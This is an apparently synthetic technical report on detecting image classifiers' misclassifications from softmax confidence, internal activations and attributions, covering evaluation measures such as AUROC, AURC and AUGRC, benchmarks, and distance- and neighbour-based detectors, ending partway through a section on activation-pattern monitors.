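# Predicting a classifier's mistakes from its internal activations and attributions

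## What does it mean for a classifier to assess its own errors?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It might label a photograph "leopard" or "jaguar", or a film review "positive" or "negative". Many modern classifiers are neural networks, and even very accurate ones get some inputs wrong. Error detection, also called failure prediction or misclassification detection, is the task of estimating whether a particular answer is wrong. The true class is unknown when the classifier is used, so the estimate has to come from the input and the numbers the network computed while producing its answer.

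Attempts to predict a classifier's errors predate deep learning. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2022), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, trace them to papers from 1995 and 1996, which did not yet cover neural networks. Neural networks made many intermediate values available, which a second program can record and compare with the values from earlier right and wrong answers. "Self-assessment" here means this kind of measurement and does not imply that the network has any awareness.

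### From pixels to a chosen class

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned during training, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on the results, which are called its activations.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) describes a typical case. Its classifier, DenseNet-121, is a convolutional network (a design that slides small filters across an image) that takes a radiograph of 320 by 320 pixels. The last block of layers outputs a grid of 10 by 10 positions with 1,024 numbers at each. Averaging over the grid leaves 1,024 numbers for the whole image, and a final layer turns these into 14 scores, one for each medical finding. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer (a design that cuts the image into square patches and processes them together),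 also computes its scores from a single list of numbers for the whole image. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) analyses a version that condenses a photograph into 768 numbers and then computes 1,000 scores from them, one for each class in the ImageNet collection.

These final scores are the logits. If $\phi(x)$ stands for the last list of activations on input $x$, the logits are $z = W\phi(x) + b$, where $W$ and $b$ are weights learned in training. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the whole list into probabilities:

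$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, softmax gives probabilities of roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier chooses the class with the largest probability, and that probability, 0.84 here, is the maximum softmax probability.

A patient's radiograph can show several findings at once, so their probabilities need not sum to one. Chapagai and colleagues therefore compute a separate probability for each finding and compare it with a separate threshold. The decision margin is how far the score lies above the threshold or, in an ordinary multi-class problem, above the nearest rival. They measure this margin in log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. A probability of 0.6 against a threshold of 0.3 gives a margin of about 1.25, so the classifier reports the finding. If the margin is negative, it does not. In both cases, the margin's distance from zero can serve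 as a confidence score, which is any number that should be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

### The error label and the error detector

We call the trained network the base classifier. Each input has an error label, which is 1 if the classifier's chosen class differs from the true class and 0 otherwise. The label depends on both the input and the network, so retraining the network may change the label for the same photograph from 1 to 0.

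An error detector is a rule or small model that scores how likely the error label is to be 1. It leaves the base classifier unchanged and never receives the true class of the input it is scoring. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, write the arrangement down in terms of a confidence score $g(x)$ and a threshold $\tau$: if $g(x) \ge \tau$ the system gives out the classifier's answer, and otherwise it withholds it. (A confidence score and an error score are the same thing with the sign turned round.)

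Suppose ViT-B/16 receives a photograph of a leopard. The network computes its 768 final activations and 1,000 logits, and softmax assigns 0.90 to "jaguar", 0.08 to "leopard" and the rest to the other 998 classes. The prediction is wrong, so the error label is 1, but the running system doesn't contain that label. If the error detector is the maximum softmax probability with a threshold of 0.80, the wrong answer passes and no one reviews it, which engineers call a silent failure. A detector that also takes the 768 activations as input might score the same image below its own threshold, and the system would then refer the photograph to a person. The rest of this report examines whether detectors that also use internal values catch more errors, and which of those values they need.

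An operator can choose a threshold that refers, for example, 20% of cases, or one that leaves at most 5% errors among the accepted answers. The operator can find this value beforehand using labelled data.

Many detectors also need labelled data for fitting. The classifier's training data is a poor source because deep networks often classify nearly all of it correctly, which leaves very few errors to learn from (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*). Researchers usually fit the detector on a calibration set instead, which consists of labelled examples separate from the test set. For example, Chapagai and colleagues randomly split the test patients of their training hospital into 3,080 for fitting detectors and 3,081 for evaluating them.

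Qiu and Miikkulainen's detector is fitted to correct a base classifier's confidence scores. They give each labelled example a target of 1 if the classifier got it right and 0 if not, then subtract the maximum softmax probability. If that probability is 0.9, the residual is −0.9 for a wrong answer and +0.1 for a right one. A second model learns to predict this residual from the input and the full list of softmax probabilities. For a new input, the confidence score is the predicted residual plus the maximum softmax probability. The method doesn't change the classifier's answers, so its accuracy stays the same.

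### The baseline

The maximum softmax probability requires no extra computation, since the network already produces it. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) established it as the standard of comparison. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how well this number separated the test examples the classifier got right from those it got wrong. The table gives four of their results. Failure AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random scores would give 0.5.

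| Test set | Classifier's error rate | Failure AUROC | Average maximum softmax probability of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.7% | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 5.0% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| IMDB (film reviews, positive or negative) | 11.9% | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The last two columns show that the probabilities are badly misleading when taken at face value but rank answers well. Wrong answers on CIFAR-10 had an average probability of 80%, but right answers tended to score even higher.

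The baseline is still in use ten years later. Jaeger and colleagues compared it with methods from several research fields, on data ranging from ordinary test images to corrupted images and unfamiliar classes, and none beat it across the whole range. Shin and Kim claim to improve on it, but they still call it the canonical baseline in 2026.

Rounding can also weaken the maximum softmax probability as a baseline. Computers store probabilities with limited precision, so a very confident network produces many values that round to exactly 1 and therefore tie. Jaeger and colleagues found that for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the baseline's failure AUROC was 0.949 at 64-bit precision and 0.859 at the usual 32-bit. A new detector could therefore appear to beat the baseline by nine points only because the baseline was computed at 32-bit precision.

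### Wrong and confident

The softmax formula partly explains confident errors. The exponential grows fast, so modest changes in logits become large changes in probability. In the three-class example above, raising the top logit from 4 to 5 lifts its probability from 0.84 to 0.94. The probabilities must also sum to one over the listed classes, which usually include no class for "none of these". When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to their digit classifier, the average probability of the chosen digit was 91%.

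Training can make a classifier's probabilities less accurate. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the loss by moving those probabilities closer to 1, and a large network has the capacity to do so. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) observed this in a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test loss rose, which means that more of its answers were right but their probabilities were less accurate.

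That result is about the networks of 2017. Zhu and colleagues cite later work that found recent non-convolutional image models to be well calibrated. But a well-calibrated classifier can still make confident mistakes. If its answers at 0.95 are right 95% of the time, one in twenty is wrong, and the probability alone doesn't show which. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) describes a search for such mistakes in classifiers whose probabilities the researchers had first corrected, so that poor calibration could not explain any they found.

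### Two neighbouring questions

Calibration asks whether stated probabilities match frequencies. In Guo and colleagues' illustration, of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. This is a property of a whole collection of answers, and it is independent of the ability to rank them. Take a classifier that is right 80% of the time and attaches 0.8 to every answer. Its calibration is perfect and it is useless for error detection, because right and wrong answers look identical. Another classifier, equally accurate, might attach 0.62 to every right answer and 0.61 to every wrong one. Its probabilities are far too low, yet a threshold between the two values would catch every error. (The name "calibration set" is a little unfortunate in this light. Fitting an error detector on one does not make anybody's probabilities match frequencies.)

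In practice, better calibration does not always improve error detection. Temperature scaling, the standard correction, divides all logits by a single number fitted on held-out data. As *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, this changes confidence but not accuracy. It also does little for error detection. Zhu and colleagues measured a failure AUROC of 0.908 for one network on CIFAR-10 before the correction and 0.892 after it, and even fitting the number on the test set brought only 0.909. Methods that improve calibration during training can make error detection much worse. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty, lowered a similar network's AUROC from 0.901 to 0.814. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to such methods reducing confidence in right and wrong answers alike, which brings the confidence levels of the two groups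 closer together.

Out-of-distribution detection tests whether an input is unlike the training data. This differs from predicting a classifier's errors, although unusual inputs do cause errors. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. Suppose it is given a photograph of an ape of a breed missing from the training data, and it outputs "ape" with a probability of 0.70. Suppose also that only half of all its answers near 0.70 are right.

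- Error detection: the answer is correct, the error label is 0, and a good error detector lets it through.
- Out-of-distribution detection: the breed is new, so a detector built to find unfamiliar inputs should flag the image.
- Calibration: 0.70 overstates how often such answers are right, which no one could discover from this photograph alone.

In the opposite case, the input is familiar but the classifier gets it wrong. For example, it might call an ordinary bear in bad light an ape, even though similar images were well represented in its training data.

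Zhu and colleagues trace the conflict between detecting misclassified inputs and detecting unfamiliar ones to where each kind lies. Misclassified familiar inputs gather near the borders between classes, where the highest class probability is low. Unfamiliar inputs can also lie on the far side of a class, away from every border, where softmax gives high probabilities. A score designed to detect unfamiliar inputs can therefore make misclassified familiar ones harder to detect. On CIFAR-100, the energy score, a popular out-of-distribution measure that combines all the logits, had a failure AUROC of 0.768, compared with 0.849 for the maximum softmax probability from the same network.

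### What else the network contains

Shin and Kim give a geometric reason to look further inside the network, even though the maximum softmax probability, a single number from its end, is hard to beat. ViT-B/16 represents each photograph with 768 numbers, which the maximum softmax probability reduces to one. For any given photograph, a tiny step along one direction in that 768-dimensional space changes this probability. Tiny steps in the 767 directions at right angles to it leave the probability unchanged, to a first approximation. Two images can therefore have the same maximum softmax probability even if the network's other computations about them differ greatly.

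Shin and Kim caution that the argument is local, since the one direction changes from image to image, and that it shows only that there is room for further information. The remaining directions might have nothing to do with correctness. When they combined activation-based distances with the maximum softmax probability in their experiments, they found that much of what the distances measure duplicates that probability.

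Some reported gains also call for caution. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.79 for a detector that monitors activations across several layers, against 0.50 to 0.55 for confidence-based methods. The spread around that average is 0.25, which is very large on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The confidence-based methods also perform close to chance, far below the 0.87 to 0.97 that Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained with confidence scores on images.

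Two kinds of internal signal might help detect a classifier's errors. An activation is the value a unit inside the network takes on a given input. An attribution is an estimate of how much a unit, or a region of the input, contributed to a chosen output. In the leopard photograph, activations would show which units responded and how strongly, while an attribution might indicate that the score for "jaguar" rested mainly on the spots, or on the foliage behind the animal. Attributions come from the same network and input as the activations, so they may only present the same information in another form. They could still help, since an answer that rests on foliage looks suspect. The question is whether attributions improve error detection beyond what activations already provide.

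## How is an error detector measured, and on which benchmarks?

Testing whether attributions help requires a measure of how well an error detector works and a set of images to test it on. Either choice can change which of two detectors ranks higher. For example, one may do better on clean photographs and the other on blurred ones.

### One ranking worked by hand

Most measures use only the order of the confidence scores. Suppose a classifier has given five answers and a detector ranks them from most to least confident. In that order, the answers are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong. An operator could accept only the first answer, or the first two, and so on up to all five. The share accepted is called the coverage.

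| Answers accepted | Last answer accepted | Coverage | Error rate among accepted answers | Accepted errors as a share of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | correct | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | 60% | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 4 | correct | 80% | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| 5 | wrong | 100% | 2/5 | 2/5 |

Failure AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each made of one correct and one wrong answer, in which the correct answer ranks higher. Three correct and two wrong answers make six pairs. The correct answer ranks higher in all but one of them, because the fourth answer is correct but ranks below the third, which is wrong. The failure AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

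AURC is the area under the risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among accepted answers against coverage. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of confidence scores for image classifiers, gives a common formula for $n$ answers:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k$$

Here $R_k$ is the error rate among the $k$ most confident answers. In the example, AURC is the average of 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which is about 0.197. A lower AURC is better. Some papers, such as *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), plot accuracy instead of error, and the area under that curve is one minus AURC.

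Excess AURC is the detector's AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ranking of the same answers. A perfect detector would rank both errors last, for an AURC of 0.13, so the excess here is about 0.067.

AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, is the average of the table's last column, 0.16. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) proposed it as a replacement for AURC in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. AURC divides the number of accepted errors by the number of accepted answers, while AUGRC divides it by the number of all answers. AUGRC is therefore the share of all inputs that end in a silent failure, averaged over acceptance levels.

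The false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate, or FPR95, is the share of wrong answers accepted at a single threshold, set just low enough to accept 95% of the correct answers. With only three correct answers, the threshold has to accept all of them. It therefore falls after the fourth answer, so one of the two errors is also accepted and FPR95 is 0.5.

AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, comes in two versions. AUPR-Error goes through the answers from least to most confident. At each error, it takes the fraction of answers so far that were errors, and then it averages these fractions. In the example they are 1/1 and 2/3, which average 0.83, matching the failure AUROC only by coincidence. AUPR-Success does the same for correct answers, going from most to least confident, and gives 0.92.

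These two versions behave very differently when errors are rare, because a random ranking has an AUPR-Error equal to the error rate and an AUPR-Success equal to the accuracy. Zhu and colleagues report both for a 110-layer network with 94.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The maximum softmax probability had an AUPR-Success of 0.99, only slightly above the 0.94 expected from random scores, and an AUPR-Error of 0.40, against 0.057 for random scores. Although its failure AUROC was 0.90, its FPR95 was 0.43, so a threshold that accepted 95% of the correct answers also accepted 43% of the errors.

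Small conventions also change published values. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) draws straight lines between the points of the AUGRC curve, which lowers the result by the error rate divided by $2n$. For the five answers above, this lowers AUGRC by 0.04, to 0.12. The difference is tiny with thousands of answers, though according to the paper it can still change a comparison. Tied scores matter more, because rounding produces many of them. Both *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* and *ShiftGuard* average over all possible orders within a tie, so the order of the images in a file doesn't affect the result.

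*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes another problem with AURC. The study trains and tests on five different splits of its data. Averaging the five AURC values can give a quite different result from pooling all the test answers before computing AURC, because each split has its own correction to the probabilities. AURC values from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless they were computed in the same way.

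### When the base classifiers differ

Failure AUROC does not depend on how often the classifier is wrong. This is harmless when two detectors are tested on the same frozen classifier. But some methods for estimating confidence also change how the classifier is trained, so each method is tested on a different set of errors. Jaeger and colleagues point out that such a method could raise its failure AUROC by making the classifier worse, if the added errors are easy to detect.

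AUGRC takes both factors into account. Traub and colleagues derive its relation to failure AUROC and accuracy (acc) for large samples:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

The formula is easier to follow with two answers, A and B, drawn at random. A's confidence sets the threshold, and AUGRC is the probability that B passes it and is wrong. With probability acc × (1 − acc), A is correct and B is wrong, and B then passes with probability 1 − AUROC. With probability (1 − acc)², both are wrong, and B passes half the time. For the five answers above, which have an accuracy of 0.6, the formula gives 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, the same as the straight-line version.

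A system with a better error detector can still produce more silent failures if its classifier is less accurate. A system with an accuracy of 0.90 and a failure AUROC of 0.80 has an AUGRC of 0.023, which means that about 23 of every 1,000 inputs become silent failures, averaged over acceptance levels. A system with an accuracy of 0.95 and a failure AUROC of 0.75 has an AUGRC of 0.013, or about 13 silent failures per 1,000 inputs.

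ConfidNet is a small network that reads a classifier's internal features and estimates the probability the classifier gives to the true class. Its original publication reported a higher failure AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with randomly chosen units switched off and averages the probabilities. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that result, but they also found that dropout had the better (lower) AURC, because training with dropout had made the classifier more accurate and this outweighed ConfidNet's better ranking. On CIFAR-100, the AURC was 0.073 for ConfidNet and 0.067 for dropout. On CIFAR-10, the difference was in the same direction but tiny.

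Researchers introduced excess AURC to remove the effect of accuracy, but it does so only partly. In a large sample, random scores have an AURC equal to the error rate, while a perfect ranking has an AURC of (1 − acc) + acc × ln(acc). The excess AURC of random scores is therefore 0.095 at an accuracy of 0.90 and 0.049 at 0.95, although the scores are equally useless in both cases.

When detectors leave the base classifier unchanged, its accuracy is a constant in the formula, so a higher failure AUROC always means a lower AUGRC, and the two measures rank the detectors in the same order. By the same formula, at an accuracy of 0.95, raising the failure AUROC by 0.02 prevents about one silent failure per 1,000 inputs, averaged over acceptance levels.

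### How much a confident error counts

AURC can still disagree with the other two when the classifier is fixed, because it gives far more weight to errors near the top of the ranking. Traub and colleagues work out the contribution of a single error at rank $t^*$ among $N$ answers. An accepted error adds $1/t$ to the error rate when $t$ answers are accepted, so its contribution to AURC is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=t^*}^{N}\frac{1}{t}$$

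Its contribution to AUGRC is $(N-t^*+1)/N^2$, which falls in a straight line from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

With five answers again, two of them wrong, errors at ranks 1 and 5 give a failure AUROC of 0.5 and an AUGRC of 0.24. Errors at ranks 2 and 4 give the same values, but AURC drops from 0.50 to 0.35 just because the top answer is now correct. This effect grows with the size of the test set. Among 10,000 answers, an error at rank 1 adds about 14 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking, but only twice as much to AUGRC.

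On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared a score from Monte Carlo dropout with one from DeepGamblers, a training method that teaches the network to hold back some probability from the classes when it is unsure. The DeepGamblers system was more accurate and ranked its errors better, yet it had the worse AURC because of a handful of its 446 errors. Four very confident errors produced the peaks in its risk-coverage curve up to about 27% coverage. Among the most confident errors of both systems, the researchers found ambiguous and mislabeled images. A detector can therefore get a worse AURC for assigning high confidence to an answer that was arguably right.

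Replacing AURC with AUGRC in a comparison of 13 confidence scores changed the top three on five of six datasets. The rankings under each measure were stable over 500 random resamplings of the test images, so the changes are unlikely to be due to chance. Jaeger and three colleagues had recommended AURC as the primary measure in 2022, and three of those four researchers also co-wrote the 2024 critique of it.

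AURC's weighting may still suit some users. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) rewrites AURC as an average loss with unequal weights, similar to those of a training loss that emphasises examples the network is already sure of. A clinic that plans to automate only its surest cases might want a measure with that emphasis. Traub and colleagues instead suggest that such users compute AUGRC over only the range of coverage that matters to them. An even simpler option is to report the error rate at a few fixed coverages, as *ShiftGuard* does at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%.

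### Better probabilities, worse rankings

The choice of measure also matters for the finding that methods for improving calibration can damage error detection. The table gives Zhu and colleagues' results for the 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, with the maximum softmax probability as the confidence score throughout. The AUGRC values are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's accuracy and AUROC using the formula above.

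| Training method | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | FPR95 | AURC × 1,000 | AUGRC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.3% | 0.901 | 0.433 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| Mixup (trains on blends of two images) | 94.7% | 0.862 | 0.407 | 16.3 | 8.3 |
| Label smoothing | 93.9% | 0.814 | 0.460 | 25.9 | 12.6 |
| Focal loss (gives less weight to examples the network finds easy) | 93.9% | 0.907 | 0.414 | 9.9 | 7.3 |
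| Flat minima | 94.4% | 0.941 | 0.394 | 5.3 | 4.7 |

Mixup would look like an improvement in a paper that reported only accuracy and FPR95, but its AURC is 70% worse. Focal loss has a slightly better failure AUROC than standard training, but it makes the classifier less accurate, and its AURC and AUGRC are slightly worse.

The damage occurs in more than one network. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested five calibration methods on ConvMixer, a newer design. On CIFAR-10, standard training reached a failure AUROC of 0.920, while the five methods ranged from 0.860 to 0.913. The later study found the same pattern on ImageNet with two larger networks.

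"Flat minima" in the last row is the remedy Zhu and colleagues propose. It combines two techniques that steer training toward weights where small changes barely affect the loss. They argue that such a network keeps a wider gap between its confidence in right answers and in wrong ones. The method also improved calibration, so the two goals are compatible. It retrains the base classifier, so it is not an error detector in the sense used here. However, it reduced AURC by 44% with no change to the confidence score, which shows how much AURC depends on the classifier.

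Results also depend on when training stops. Zhu and colleagues observed that test accuracy kept rising in the last phases of training while failure AUROC fell. A detector's measured advantage over the maximum softmax probability could therefore depend on which checkpoint a researcher used.

### A broad comparison and its successors

Before 2022, different research groups tested their confidence scores on different tasks, and often against few of their competitors. Jaeger and colleagues built a common benchmark, FD-Shifts, to put them together. It starts from six image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), iWildCam (wildlife cameras), CAMELYON (microscope images of tissue) and BREEDS (a regrouping of ImageNet). Besides ordinary test images, it includes three kinds of distribution shift:

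- Corruptions: 15 types of damage, such as noise or blur, at five levels of intensity.
- New varieties of known classes, such as a breed absent from training, or tissue images from another hospital.
- Entirely new classes, which the classifier cannot get right. For this test the benchmark leaves out errors on familiar images.

Some of the scores were simple functions of the output, such as the maximum softmax probability, the largest logit, or the entropy of the probabilities (how widely they are spread). Others averaged 50 runs with dropout. In ConfidNet, DeepGamblers and one other method, a network learned the score. The table gives selected results for convolutional networks, as AURC × 1,000.

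| Confidence score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | iWildCam | CAMELYON | CAMELYON, shifted | CIFAR-100 with new classes from Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 5.6 | 93 | 62 | 10.1 | 143 | 321 |
| The same, averaged over dropout runs | 5.2 | 81 | 53 | 6.9 | 151 | 318 |
| Largest logit | 6.4 | 94 | 90 | 10.1 | 143 | 270 |
| ConfidNet | 5.3 | 89 | 143 | 5.0 | 132 | 285 |
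| DeepGamblers | 5.4 | 89 | 101 | 4.1 | 218 | 291 |

On plain CIFAR-10 the methods score almost the same, so testing only there could easily put any of them first. DeepGamblers scores best on familiar tissue images and worst on shifted ones. ConfidNet's AURC (lower is better) is more than twice the baseline's on wildlife photographs. The largest logit scores best only when new classes appear. No published method beat the softmax baselines, including the one with dropout, across the whole range of tests.

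On a vision transformer, they also tested the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the network's activations on an image lie from its activations on training images. It was the best score when SVHN classes were missing from training, with an AURC of 0.124 against 0.147 for the maximum softmax probability. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images it was clearly worse, at 0.0015 against 0.00095. Activations can evidently signal strongly that an image is unfamiliar without predicting ordinary mistakes well.

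These rankings are several years old, and their AURC values have the weakness that Traub and colleagues described. When Traub and colleagues recomputed the benchmark with AUGRC, they again found that no score consistently beat the maximum softmax probability, although averaging over dropout runs helped in most settings. ImageNet results from 2026 look similar. *probly* (2026), a software library with its own benchmark, compared many uncertainty methods on a ResNet-50 network and found a single ordinary network "highly competitive". Evidential methods, which train a network to output an amount of evidence for each class, did worse than that baseline throughout.

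*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) changes the task by letting a system give each input two scores, one for the risk of an ordinary error and one for unfamiliarity, and extends AURC to pairs of thresholds. This fits the results from FD-Shifts, where the best score for new classes was rarely the best for familiar ones. An error detector that combines several internal signals could benefit from using two scores, but a gain on the joint task would not show whether it had improved at detecting ordinary errors or unfamiliar inputs.

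### What the test beds can show

Accurate classifiers leave few errors to study. The accuracies that Jaeger and colleagues report for their ordinary test images translate into the following numbers.

| Test bed | Errors per 10,000 images, convolutional network | Errors per 10,000 images, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 565 | 124 |
| SVHN | 391 | 270 |
| CAMELYON | 601 | 205 |
| BREEDS | 928 | 208 |
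| CIFAR-100 | 2,674 | 838 |
| iWildCam | 2,399 | 3,788 |

The transformer makes only 124 errors on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. If one of them moves from the bottom of the ranking to the top, failure AUROC drops by 0.008. Setting aside half the images as a calibration set leaves about 62 errors for fitting a detector and 62 for testing it. That is very few for a detector with hundreds of activations as inputs, and a claimed gain of 0.01 or 0.02 in AUROC needs a confidence interval. Some of the errors are labelling mistakes, as the DeepGamblers case showed. CIFAR-10 remains useful for quick checks and for comparison with older papers.

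CIFAR-100 has the same small images as CIFAR-10, 32 by 32 pixels, but classifiers make several times as many errors on it. Neither dataset is an obvious choice for testing attributions of image regions, because such small images leave little room for a background that an attribution map could pick out. SVHN is even narrower in content, with only ten digits. Benchmarks often use its images as unfamiliar inputs for a classifier trained on another dataset, which tests the detection of such inputs more than the prediction of mistakes.

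ImageNet provides more errors to work with. Zhu and colleagues' ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.14%, so it misclassified almost 12,000 of the 50,000 validation images. The images are large and many of the 1,000 classes are closely related, so there are plausible confusions to explain. Newer networks make fewer errors, but still enough to fit and properly test a detector with many inputs.

ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of ImageNet, can supply as many errors as a researcher wants, but the failure AUROC then depends on the mix of corruptions. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) observes that researchers usually pool all corruptions and compute one failure AUROC, although no camera in use encounters that mix. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of slightly noisy images and 60% of heavily blurred ones, and a detector can recognise blur but has no other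 information about errors. Its failure AUROC is 0.5 within each group. The pooled value is 0.77 if the test set contains equal numbers of both, and 0.61 if only 5% of the images are blurred. Detectors that read activations may well pick up the type of corruption, so an impressive pooled result should be reported with separate results for each corruption. The separate results are also incomplete, because they omit the pooled value's comparisons between correct answers in one group and wrong answers in another.

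Medical images are closer to a setting where someone would act on the detector's output. They also include natural shifts between hospitals and scanners, which Chapagai and colleagues use in their radiograph study. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both AURC and AUGRC. When its system declines to classify an image, the study assigns the image to a radiologist and does not count it as correctly classified. Neither AURC nor AUGRC includes the cost of that review or the chance that the radiologist is also wrong, so a better ranking is only part of the case for using a detector in a clinic. Medical test sets can also be small. Each test split in this study has 1,000 images.

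Some medical tasks have no clear error label. Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, for example to outline a tumour, and an outline can be slightly or badly wrong. Failure AUROC then requires an arbitrary cut-off between success and failure. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, avoid this by computing the risk-coverage curve from a risk that varies continuously with the overlap between the predicted and true outlines. On five public collections of 3D scans, disagreement between the outlines from several separately trained networks was the most reliable sign of a poor segmentation.

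Zenk and colleagues also give a medical example of how an unfamiliar input differs from an error. Every scan from a new hospital is technically out of distribution, but the model may fail on only some of them.

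## How can errors be read from activation patterns alone?

A researcher can run the base classifier on labelled images, store the activations, and later check whether a new image's activations resemble those from images it classified correctly. Some detectors measure this resemblance as a distance, some match patterns of active and inactive units, and others use a second model trained on the activations.

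### Distance to a class mean

The most compact record is one average per class. If $\mu_c$ is the average of the last list of activations, $\phi(x)$, over the training images of class $c$, the Mahalanobis distance from an input $x$ to the class is

$$D_c(x) = \sqrt{(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the covariance, which describes how much each unit varies within a class and how the units vary together. If the units varied independently, the formula would divide each unit's deviation from the mean by that unit's spread, square the results, add them up and take the square root. A deviation of 1 would then add 0.25 to the sum for a unit with a spread of 2, and 4 for a unit with a spread of 0.5. The confidence score is the negative of the distance to either the nearest class mean or the mean of the predicted class.

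For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, the detector stores 1,000 mean vectors of 768 numbers each and one 768-by-768 matrix, about 1.4 million numbers in all. It needs no examples of errors.

The distance works poorly when a misclassified image has activations typical of the wrong class. The classifier computes its logits from the same activations, so if it labels a leopard photograph "jaguar" with a probability of 0.90, the photograph's activations are probably fairly close to the jaguar mean. The distance then assigns high confidence to the error. This may explain the distance's weak result on ordinary CIFAR-10 images in Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark. The formula also assumes that each class forms a single cluster around its mean. If half the leopard photographs are close-ups of faces and half show distant animals in trees, the mean may fall in a gap between the two groups.

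### Agreement among nearest neighbours

A detector can avoid assumptions about the shape of a class by keeping the training activations themselves. It finds the $k$ stored images whose activations are closest to those of the new input and computes the share that belong to the predicted class $\hat y$:

$$A_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(x)} \mathbf{1}[y_i = \hat y(x)]$$

Here $N_k(x)$ is the set of neighbours and $y_i$ is the true class of neighbour $i$. If the leopard photograph's ten nearest neighbours are six leopards and four jaguars, its agreement with the answer "jaguar" is only 0.4.

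Trust Score, a related measure, divides an input's distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one by its distance to the predicted class. Corbière, Thome and colleagues compared it with the maximum softmax probability in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019). Trust Score had a higher failure AUROC for a small network on MNIST (0.975 against 0.971), but a lower one on CIFAR-10 (0.885 against 0.915) and CIFAR-100 (0.842 against 0.857). They suggest that distances become less meaningful in higher dimensions, where all points tend to be about equally far apart.

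Storage and search time are the other difficulty. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so storing 768 activations for each takes almost a billion numbers. When Corbière and colleagues applied Trust Score to road scenes, where every training pixel is a potential neighbour, they had to sample a small percentage of them.

Neighbours may still be useful alongside softmax. In *Machine metacognition improves classification performance and uncertainty quantification*, researchers trained an EfficientNet, a convolutional network, to recognise melanoma from 10,000 close-up photographs of skin. They passed its second-to-last layer's activations to a nearest-neighbour algorithm and combined several measures of how consistent each image's neighbourhood was. They fitted three logistic models, one on the softmax outputs, one on the neighbourhood measures and one on both. They report that adding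 the neighbourhood measures to softmax improved results substantially, especially for high-confidence errors.

This design is sensible because comparing the first model with the third isolates what the neighbourhood adds. But the title claims both better classification and better uncertainty estimates, and a second model can help to diagnose melanoma without predicting the first model's mistakes.

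### Recording which units respond

A pattern monitor reduces each activation to a yes or a no. Many networks use a function that outputs zero for negative inputs, so a unit is either active or silent. The monitor writes $b_j(x) = 1$ if unit $j$ is active and 0 if not, and collects the patterns $P_c$ that occurred on training images of class $c$. For a new image with predicted class $c$, it counts the mismatches with the closest recorded pattern:

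$$H_c(x) = \min_{p \in P_c} \sum_j |b_j(x) - p_j|$$

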